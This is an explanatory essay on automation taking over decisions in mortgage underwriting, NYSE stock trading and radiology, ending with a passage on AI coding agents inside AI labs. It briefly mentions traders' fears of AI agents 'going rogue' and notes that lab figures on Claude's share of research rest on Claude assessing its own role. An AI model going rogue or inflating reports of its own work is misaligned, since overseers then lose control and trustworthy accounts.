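Between 1995 and 2002, changes to Loan Prospector's formula turned a "caution" into an "accept" for nearly a third of low- and moderate-income applications, without any underwriter having to change their mind. The people with the most influence over who gets an American mortgage are now the staff at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac who choose the data, the formula and the cut-off, and the executives and regulators who decide how much risk the companies may take.

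Lenders could read and interpret the guidelines that the two companies had previously written for the industry. The software's formulas were secret, and lenders received only the result and some feedback. According to *Mortgage Automation Threat* (Feldman, 1996), the companies' financial regulator noted in 1996 that they could now evaluate applications directly and collect data on all of them. Feldman mainly worried that two subsidised companies would dominate the market for the software, which they did.

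Lenders have kept some power over the rules. Since 2004 Fannie Mae has offered them Custom DU, a version of its system in which a lender can write its own rules for different mortgages, test them and put changes into effect. Even with Custom DU, the lender's staff use their judgement when they write a rule, which the software then applies to every applicant.

American law requires lenders to explain refusals but leaves them free to automate the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender can't just cite a low score and must name what lowered it, such as too much debt or missed payments. This is harder if another company wrote the scoring formula and keeps it secret. A good explanation helps the applicant correct an error or apply again,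 but a lender can provide one without a person having reviewed the application.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. When lenders rely on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

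In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. A bank employee who merely signs off on the score therefore does not take the process outside Article 22.

The right to human intervention brings a person into the decision only when an applicant uses it. Applicants the software approves have little reason to do so, so most approvals can remain automatic, much as they were under Loan Prospector.

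## Stock trading: human price-setting replaced by algorithms

An offer to buy or sell shares can become a losing one in a fraction of a second, whereas a mortgage applicant can wait days for an underwriter. At the New York Stock Exchange, software took over most of the decisions that people on the trading floor used to make. The number of people working on the floor fell from about 3,000 around 2000 to about 500 in 2020.

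### What people on the floor decided

Until 2008 the NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, who worked for an independent trading firm and ran the market in that stock from a post on the trading floor. The exchange described the job in its proposal to abolish it, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008). The specialist collected bids and offers, published the highest bid and the lowest offer as the current quote, matched buyers with sellers and ran auctions.

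Specialists also traded with their own firm's money. Under the rules, they were supposed to step in when a shortage of buyers or sellers would make the price jump, and to stay out when customers could trade with each other. Publishing the best bid was close to clerical work, but deciding whether to buy during heavy selling took judgement, because the firm would lose money if the price kept falling.

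Floor brokers decided how to carry out customers' orders. A pension fund that asked for 30,000 IBM shares all at once might drive up the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) describes how a broker could instead stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time through the day. In Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013), one veteran recalled walking into the crowd around a post to see who wanted to buy or sell, then deciding how aggressively to trade.

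### How software took over each choice

The NYSE automated the specialist's work in stages. In early 2003 software began publishing a new quote whenever the best bid or offer changed. At the end of 2006 the exchange introduced the Hybrid Market, in which software paired each incoming order with the best offers in an electronic order book, a ranked list of customers' standing offers. The time to execute an order at the market price fell from 10 seconds to less than one, according to *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011).

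Specialist firms wrote algorithms to trade for the firms' own accounts. The algorithms received notice of each incoming order and could respond by adding to the quote, offering a better price or trading. Staff set the parameters beforehand, but nobody could stop or change a message once the algorithm had sent it to the order book, so people had no direct role in that trade.

In October 2008 the SEC approved replacing specialists with "designated market makers". Unlike specialists, these market makers did not see orders before everyone else, but they could give the exchange a schedule of how many shares they would trade at each price. Meanwhile, brokers' customers were switching to algorithms that split a large order into small pieces and chose when to send each one. Hendershott and colleagues report that by 2007 virtually every large brokerage offered them.

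Rising volume had made the manual system hard to sustain. Dan Labovitz, who worked on the Hybrid Market, recalls in Markets Media that managers considered expanding the floor but decided it would cost too much. He also says that no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* reports that Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, thought specialists could never handle the volume needed to compete with automated markets.

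### Why a slow trader loses money

An average NYSE trade took 14 seconds in 2005, while electronic rivals took a second or less. New federal rules required exchanges to trade at the best price available anywhere, but let them ignore any market that could not respond within one second. By 2008 the fastest traders completed a transaction in three to seven milliseconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is long enough for such a trader to make 35 to 80 consecutive trades.

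This delay is expensive for anyone who posts a quote, because others can still trade at the quoted price after it has gone out of date. Suppose a share is worth $100.00 and a market maker offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. The market maker earns one cent a share on an ordinary trade. If news then raises the share's value to $100.10, a faster trader can still buy at $100.01, and the market maker loses nine cents a share.

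Let h be the distance between the quote and the share's value, J the size of the jump, and p the fraction of shares that trade against an outdated quote. The average profit per share is

(1 − p)h − p(J − h) = h − pJ

The market maker breaks even when h, the distance between its quote and the share's value, equals pJ, the chance of getting caught by a price jump times the size of the jump. With jumps of 10 cents, an algorithm that gets caught on 10 per cent of its shares can quote one cent from the share's value. A person who approves each quote and gets caught on 30 per cent must quote three cents away. To match the algorithm's price and still make a profit, the person would need to add judgement worth more than two cents a share. Judgement worth one cent a share would improve the decisions, but the market maker would still lose a cent a share at the algorithm's price.

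A human market maker who quotes a wider spread loses ordinary customers to the algorithm, which offers them a better price. A larger fraction of the market maker's remaining trades are then with people exploiting an outdated quote, which forces the spread wider still.

Research on changes at the NYSE supports the idea that speed affects these losses. The exchange introduced automatic quoting for different shares at different times in 2003, which let Hendershott and colleagues estimate its effect. For large companies, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed because people who posted offers lost less to better-informed traders. They found no clear effect for smaller companies. Hendershott and Moulton found that these losses grew and the gap widened when the Hybrid Market sped up execution, though prices became more efficient. Unlike faster quoting, which helps the person making an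 offer, faster execution also helps traders who want to exploit that offer.

*Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2000) compared trading in similar companies' shares on the New York floor and the automated Paris exchange, and found that it cost 14 basis points more in Paris, or $14 on a $10,000 order. The two countries' markets differed in other ways, and the comparison predates modern algorithms. Still, it suggests that floor trading was declining for reasons other than poor decisions by traders.

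### Fewer people and a smaller share of trades

The counts below cover slightly different groups, but the direction is clear.

| Date | People on the NYSE floor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | 3,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| May 2010 | about 1,500 | Los Angeles Times |
| May 2013 | 700 (traders only) | Fortune |
| March 2020 | about 500 | Flanagan |

The figures for 2000 and 2010 come from the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*, and the 2020 figure is from Flanagan's *Trading Loses ‘Color’* (2020). They show a fall of about five-sixths in two decades.

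The floor lost work because trading moved to other venues and the NYSE executed more of its remaining trades automatically. The exchange handled 90 per cent of the volume in its listed shares in 1962 and 35 per cent in 2010 (VanderMey, *By the numbers*, 2010). Electronic trading made up 15 per cent of the NYSE's total during an early phase of the Hybrid Market (WatersTechnology, *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time*) and about 80 per cent of volume just before the pandemic (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020).

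The NYSE's main exchange handled 13.5 per cent of US share volume in 2019, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), a report from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. If people handled the 20 per cent of that volume that was not electronic, they handled roughly 2.7 per cent of the national total. Flanagan reports that floor brokers handled about a third of the NYSE's orders, which would raise their share of the national total to roughly 4.5 per cent. The larger figure probably includes orders that brokers entered on a handheld device and software then executed.

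The algorithmic share of trading is hard to measure because researchers cannot see directly whether a person or a program generated an order (Hendershott et al.). Algorithms accounted for an estimated third of US volume in 2007. By 2009, high-frequency trading, which is only one kind of algorithmic trading, made up about half of all trades. The total today is therefore probably well above half, and *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) says that algorithms now dominate financial markets.

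Market activity grew, but the jobs did not come back. The NYSE's president said the exchange received about 350 billion order messages on a volatile day around 2021 and 1.2 trillion on a peak day in April 2025 (Roytburg, 2025, *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*). In November 2026, *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported that the exchange had passed a trillion in a day for the third time. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, 1.2 trillion messages is about 50 million a second. Many messages place or cancel orders without leading to a trade, so the total overstates the number of trades, but no floor staff could review that many. The exchange also uses AI to look for market manipulation, because people cannot keep up.

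Some of the lost floor jobs may have reappeared as jobs for engineers, researchers and compliance staff. Exchanges built data centres, brokerages developed algorithms, and the team that supports the NYSE floor's technology took on more work, according to a broker quoted by the NYSE. But employment totals are too broad to measure how many jobs this created. SIFMA counted nearly a million people in the American securities industry in 2020, including asset managers and investment bankers. The 2,500 jobs lost from the floor equal about a quarter of one per cent of that number, so adding as many engineering jobs would barely change the total. The total could also grow for unrelated reasons, such as growth in investment advice.

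### Where people remained

As of 2023, the NYSE was the only one of the 13 registered American stock exchanges that still had human floor traders (University at Buffalo, 2023). They mostly work on large or complex orders and on the opening and closing auctions. An auction gathers orders over a period and executes them together at a single price, so a trader gains little from being a millisecond faster. In the formula above, the person's p is no longer much higher than the algorithm's, so even a little useful judgement can justify using a person.

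The exchange's rules also protect this work. Most traders must submit their orders for the closing auction by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers can enter and change special "D-Orders" until seconds before 4:00. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, estimate that the fees for these orders earned the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. Brokers' large role in the auction therefore does not prove that customers value their judgement, because some customers may be paying only for the extra ten minutes.

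Other floor work is still shrinking. A broker who held matching orders to buy and sell the same share used to announce the trade aloud at the market maker's post. In March 2026 the SEC approved a rule that removes the market maker from these trades and has brokers announce them electronically (Federal Register, 2026). The NYSE explained that customers now negotiate such trades away from the floor.

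The traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* expect to keep some of their work, citing the risk of AI agents going rogue and the value of personal relationships. They have a stake in this forecast, but relationships may matter more than a few milliseconds of speed in the work they expect to keep.

### The 2020 floor closure

On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and kept trading electronically. Market makers' algorithms continued to run, but their staff could not step in on the floor, and floor brokers could not trade. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, and some market makers followed in June. Nasdaq had no trading floor, so researchers could compare shares on the two exchanges to separate the closure's effect from the pandemic's.

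Ringgenberg and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for NYSE shares relative to Nasdaq shares, and that pricing errors grew, by 2 to 6 per cent according to the University at Buffalo. The researchers compared two partial reopenings and concluded that people talking in person pass on information that algorithms lack. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine.

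Hu and Murphy found that parts of the NYSE's closing auction worked better while the trading floor was closed. Before the auction, the exchange publishes a running forecast of the closing price. During the closure, the gap between the 3:55 p.m. forecast and the final price narrowed by about 106 basis points, or 31 per cent. The volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final amount. Both changes reversed when the floor reopened.

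These results conflict less than they seem. The closure removed D-Orders along with the people who entered them, and a forecast becomes more accurate when fewer orders can arrive after it. Ringgenberg and colleagues mostly measured trading costs and price errors, which a better forecast doesn't necessarily improve. In a later version of their paper, Hu and Murphy put more weight on closing prices that reverse afterwards, a sign that the auction set them too high or too low. Such reversals are more common on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which Hu and Murphy attribute to large last-minute imbalances between buyers and sellers. They also suggested in 2020 that brokers' privileges at the close might partly subsidise firms that keep the gap between buying and selling prices narrow during the rest of the day.

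The exchanges' own studies are weaker evidence, partly because each exchange was promoting its own way of trading. NYSE researchers found that trading costs rose after the floor closed, but they compared a market crash with the recovery that followed. Nasdaq found that its closing auctions' lead over the NYSE's grew by 15 per cent when the floor shut (Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*), which suggests that the people on the floor had been helping.

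The best-controlled evidence therefore indicates that people improved prices modestly during the day, while their effect on the closing auction is disputed. The reopening also showed that the floor needed few people. On the first day back, with a quarter of the brokers present, D-Orders made up 19.1 per cent of the closing auction, more than half of their 32.9 per cent average before the closure.

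### The flash crash and limits set in advance

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 700 points within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. On some electronic exchanges, shares in established companies briefly traded for a penny. When prices hit preset limits, the NYSE's software suspended automatic trading and gave the people on the floor a chance to act. For about 15 minutes they were shouting orders and picking up telephones again, the Los Angeles Times reported.

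Prices fell less on the NYSE than on rival exchanges, which floor traders took as proof of their value. Some experts argued that the NYSE's slowdown in trading made the crash worse and delayed the recovery. Both are possible. A pause can prevent absurd prices on one exchange, but that exchange's staff cannot slow down the whole market, so traders who want to sell immediately can send their orders to another exchange that is still open, where there may be even fewer buyers.

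Regulators responded with controls that apply across exchanges. Price bands keep each share's trades within a set range around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share halts on every exchange. Regulators also tightened an older rule that stops the entire market after a large fall in one day. Brokers must automatically block orders that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes before those orders reach an exchange. In March 2026 the NYSE gave its floor brokers wider access to such risk limits and to "kill switches" that cut off trading in an emergency, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026).

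As with Freddie Mac's lending rules, people set these limits in advance and software applies them to each order, so the limits do not raise the share of decisions that people make. A kill switch lets someone intervene during trading, but it cannot correct a single price.

Trading halts can bring people back into the decision. When a share hits its price band, a five-minute pause gives a market maker on the floor time to look at the orders and set the reopening price by hand. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) compared reopening auctions before and after the exchange's market makers returned from several weeks of remote work in January 2021. Reopening prices were closer to the prices of the next two minutes after the return. The exchange was again assessing its own product, and the market had become more volatile between the two periods, so the improvement may not be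 entirely due to the people. But the halt had removed the disadvantage that drove them out of ordinary trading, since no rival could trade the share while they were deciding.

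## Radiology: more radiologists after machines learned to read scans

Software took over most decisions on the trading floor because people were too slow. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms and other medical images, usually have hours or days for each case. Even so, in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

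Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, and they are better paid. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist's estimate that their number has grown by about 10 per cent, and is also the source of the pay and vacancy figures below. The figure for training places comes from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The official projection comes from GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a republished CNN report.

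| United States | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | about 10% more than in 2016 | – |
| Average pay | $571,000 (2025) | up 9% in a year |
| Training places offered | 1,208 (2025) | a record, up 4% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 (May 2026) | 1,470 of them open for over 60 days |
| Projected growth in employment, 2024–2034 | 5% | 3% for all occupations |

Mousa puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The two pay figures probably come from successive annual surveys, since a 9 per cent rise on $520,000 is about $567,000.

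In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower claim was closer to the truth. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. Hinton's forecast was wrong mainly because he assumed that better image analysis would mean fewer radiologists.

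### More scans to read

Rising demand is the best-supported reason for the growth in jobs, and several of its causes don't depend on AI. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, reports that older people have scans at least twice as often as the rest of the population, and that the large baby-boom generation is now passing 65. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits, or because a scan is quicker than a full examination.

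Mousa argues that faster reading can create demand for scans, as it did when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans, which combine many X-rays into cross-sections of the body. After departments went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report on an admitted patient fell from 84 hours to 35. Doctors began to order scans that used to be too slow to be useful, such as whole-body CT after an accident. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 per cent.

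That growth could have offset the time saved on some types of scan but not others. If every type of scan had grown by 60 per cent, and radiologists everywhere had matched Vancouver's gains, total reading time would have risen by about 26 per cent for X-rays and fallen by about 19 per cent for CT. CT probably grew faster than average, so its reading time may have fallen less, or not at all. Scanners also became faster in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the demand came from quicker reading.

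Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that AI has had a similar effect by making scans faster and cheaper. This is doubtful, at least for waiting times. Reports on American outpatients took more than twice as long in 2023 as in 2014, according to a study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Shorter waits cannot have drawn in more patients if waits were getting longer. More likely, demand grew for other reasons and radiologists could not keep up.

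### What the software left for radiologists to do

Reading images is also a smaller part of the job than Hinton's forecast implied. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing other work. Assuming this other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, 22 per cent more scans would keep the same number of radiologists busy if software halved reading time. Caseloads have recently grown by more than that. If software did all the reading, it would take 56 per cent more scans to keep them busy.

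Radiologists who work remotely and read scans all day are more exposed to automation than the average radiologist. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

So far, AI has often saved radiologists little time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are real (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). A five-year study of a Norwegian hospital group found that software for spotting fractures moved patients through emergency care faster but did not save radiologists time (Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*).

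Faster reading may also achieve little if the delay lies elsewhere. In a British trial, software moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with the software and 46 days without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* reports a median wait of 53 days for a CT scan in both groups.

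Many tools are narrow or unreliable. Most detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers did not use, according to Mousa, because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

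These weaknesses are well documented, but they explain only why AI did not reduce employment. A tool that saves no time would leave the number of radiologists unchanged, so the growth must have come from demand. The past decade is also a weak test of how AI could affect the profession, because its use has been limited. Estimates of the share of American radiologists who use AI range from about 30 per cent for routine use in 2025 to 48 per cent for any use in 2024.

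### Who has to sign the report

The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA requires makers of software that assists physicians to show only that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Software that works without a physician must also detect images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones, and leave them unread.

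Liability is another obstacle to replacing radiologists. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one software fault could harm many patients at once. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that software vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists could not be sure who would be liable for a mistake. Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals replaced them.

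Medicare's past payments show how strongly such rules can influence hospitals. From 2001 it paid an extra $7 for each screening mammogram that a radiologist read with computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74 per cent of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics had found that the seven clinics with the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

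Rules on payment and liability are a good explanation of why physicians still make the final decision, but not of why the number of physicians grew. The rules require a physician's reading but do not specify how long it should take, so a hospital could comply by having a few radiologists sign hundreds of reports written by software. An aviation rule that requires two pilots, by contrast, also fixes the number of pilot jobs on each flight.

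A shortage of training places is another common explanation. The law firm Reed Smith writes that training programmes are not keeping pace with demand, but gives no data. Training takes five or six years, so the supply of radiologists responds slowly to demand. This helps to explain high pay and unfilled posts, but it cannot explain why there are more radiologists, since a limit on training would hold their number down.

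### The Swedish mammography trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

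In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Software assessed each mammogram first to determine whether a second radiologist would also read it, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found by the end of follow-up | 80.5% | 73.8% |
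| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because a screening programme can detect more cancers without preventing any harm, if the extra ones would never have caused illness. The trial narrowly met its main aim, which was to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

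The improvement in detection is clearer than the benefit to patients. The percentages in the table imply that radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening than the control group did, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not follow women long enough to tell these apart. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer larger ones, but Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences statistically.

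AI also cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from two human readings per mammogram to about 1.12, so roughly seven in eight mammograms had only one reader. The number of mammograms would have to rise by 79 per cent for radiologists to do as many readings as before. A radiologist still decided every case, so the human share of decisions did not fall.

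The workforce figures above are American, and radiologists in the United States usually read screening mammograms alone, so the same change would not remove a reader there. Britain also uses two readers, and its radiologists' workloads have grown by more than 30 per cent in five years, faster than their numbers, according to professional figures quoted by the Lithuanian software company Oxipit. Rising workloads like these can let the profession grow even as each scan needs fewer readings. Mammography is only part of radiologists' work, and Gommers suggests in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that they could spend the saved time on other clinical tasks.

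British researchers are now testing a similar change on a much larger scale. Their trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### The 2026 dispute over AI-only readings

Some American hospital executives want to remove the radiologist from most normal mammograms. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal" of radiologists immediately if regulators allowed it. He proposed that AI read the images first and that radiologists check only those it marked as abnormal, which he argued would save money and let more women be screened. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer" (Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital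 system says he’s ready to replace*).

In support, David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, said that when its AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. He later complained of being misrepresented and said the claim covered only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*.

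Lubarsky's error rate of 3 in 10,000 is low partly because few women at a screening have cancer. In a large German study, radiologists without AI found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Software that cleared everyone in such a group would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Lubarsky's figure is also hard to compare with the Swedish trial, where about 18 in 10,000 women developed an interval cancer after two radiologists had screened them. It probably uses a shorter follow-up or a different definition of error.

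Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately injure and kill patients. He gave no data for this. His prediction looks too sweeping for low-risk mammograms, since the Swedish trial found no sign of harm from having one reader instead of two, although it did not test AI-only reading.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, questioned the savings. Radiologists' labour is less than 1 per cent of the county health department's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million, he said in a talk reported by AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The department expects a yearly deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, so even replacing every radiologist would cover less than 8 per cent of that deficit. This weakens the claim that AI could rescue a hospital's finances, but a saving of several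 million dollars could still tempt a manager. Katz's argument about access to screening does not depend on the size of the saving.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since executives want lower costs and radiologists want to keep their work. Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that two professional bodies, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America, had earlier asked the FDA to delay any route to approval for autonomous software in radiology. The two groups argued that researchers had not established how to show that such software works reliably at different hospitals.

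### Where software may already read alone

The first AI that regulators authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation came from outside radiology. In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it refers patients to an eye specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker agrees to compensate clinics for damages caused by the software's errors if they followed the instructions, which deals with part of the liability problem.

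In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink is certified to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested it on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could clear 15 to 20 per cent of them, with a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent. A physician still validates the results there because Dutch law requires it. This is direct evidence that the law can keep people in a decision when a hospital has software that could make it without them, although the evidence comes from Oxipit's own account.

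Letting software clear some chest X-rays without a physician would barely affect employment at Leiden. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and reading one takes three to four minutes. Clearing 15 to 20 per cent of them automatically would take people out of 3,450 to 4,600 decisions a year but save only roughly 170 to 310 hours, well under a fifth of a full-time job.

Automation could do more in breast screening, because about 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Radiologists still read the rest. Vara monitors each site and returns it to human reading if the rate of detected cancers or recalled patients moves outside set limits.

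The autopilot comparison is misleading for the individual patient. Pilots can take over during the flight, but Vara's monitoring detects a problem from statistics on many women, some of whom may already have received a wrong result. People oversee the system as a whole but don't review each mammogram it clears, so they would make a smaller share of the decisions.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that in the main study behind the product, which covered 463,094 German women, radiologists still read the mammograms and chose whether to use the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without. These results suggest that the software helps radiologists, but provide little evidence about how safely it works without them. Whether programmes can use it alone will depend on national screening guidelines, and Vara does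 not expect programmes to do so immediately.

American companies are developing software that drafts the radiologist's whole report. None of it had FDA authorisation in June 2026, but some radiology practices were already using it in research studies, according to Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). One product, Aidoc's First Read, was still investigational at the end of November, when the company released a study of more than 20,000 cases (Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026)). A radiologist who edits a draft is still formally involved in the decision, even if they change very little.

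Less specialised staff could also take over some readings. In the Norwegian hospitals, patients go home if the software finds no fracture on their X-ray, unless the emergency doctor asks for another opinion (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group*). Radiographers, who take the X-rays, can override the software, and did so in 19 per cent of 1,052 examinations at one hospital. The people who share in these decisions need not be radiologists. At a European congress in March 2026, the radiologist Gleeson warned that patients could be harmed if staff without national training or quality control read scans with AI (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026).

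The strongest official support for reading scans without people is for tuberculosis screening. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises that software may be used "in place of human readers" to screen the chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. In *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, WHO reports that three software products were about as accurate as human readers, whose accuracy varied widely. The software scores each image, and those running the screening choose the score above which a patient goes for further tests. The software cannot detect other lung diseases, which a human reader might notice.

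WHO's experts accepted that drawback partly because many places have too few radiologists, and doctors without special training often read the X-rays instead. In July 2026, two suppliers agreed on software prices for public and non-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026). Where nobody is available to read the X-rays, the software can increase screening without putting any radiologist out of work.

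## Software development: engineers supervising AI agents

Decades ago, most programmers stopped checking the instructions their computers execute, whereas a physician still makes the final reading of almost every American scan. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine code themselves, choosing each processor instruction and the memory location for each number. IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, let them write something close to algebra, which a compiler turned into machine code. Compilers have made nearly all of those low-level choices since. Meanwhile, the number of Americans who program for a living grew from a few thousand to well over a million, partly because cheaper programming made many more programs worth writing.

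Compilers follow fixed rules, so one that has handled thousands of programs correctly will almost certainly handle the next one correctly. An AI coding agent instead starts from a request in ordinary language, which leaves many choices open. It writes, runs and revises code until the result seems to meet the request, and someone then has to check whether its choices were good.

### Who decides at the leading AI companies

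AI companies use agents heavily and publish data about their use, but they also sell the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar division of work. The company's model, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*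 (2026). Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One Claude model studied how staff did each kind of task and another rated how automated it was, so the figures depend on Claude's assessment of its own role.

The typical division in late 2026 looks like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to build or study | People, sometimes from an agent's suggestions |
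| Design | People choose the overall approach, and agents settle many details |
| Coding | Mostly agents, with people stepping in when the work goes wrong |
| Review | Agents check most lines on the largest projects, and people check samples |
| Release | People |

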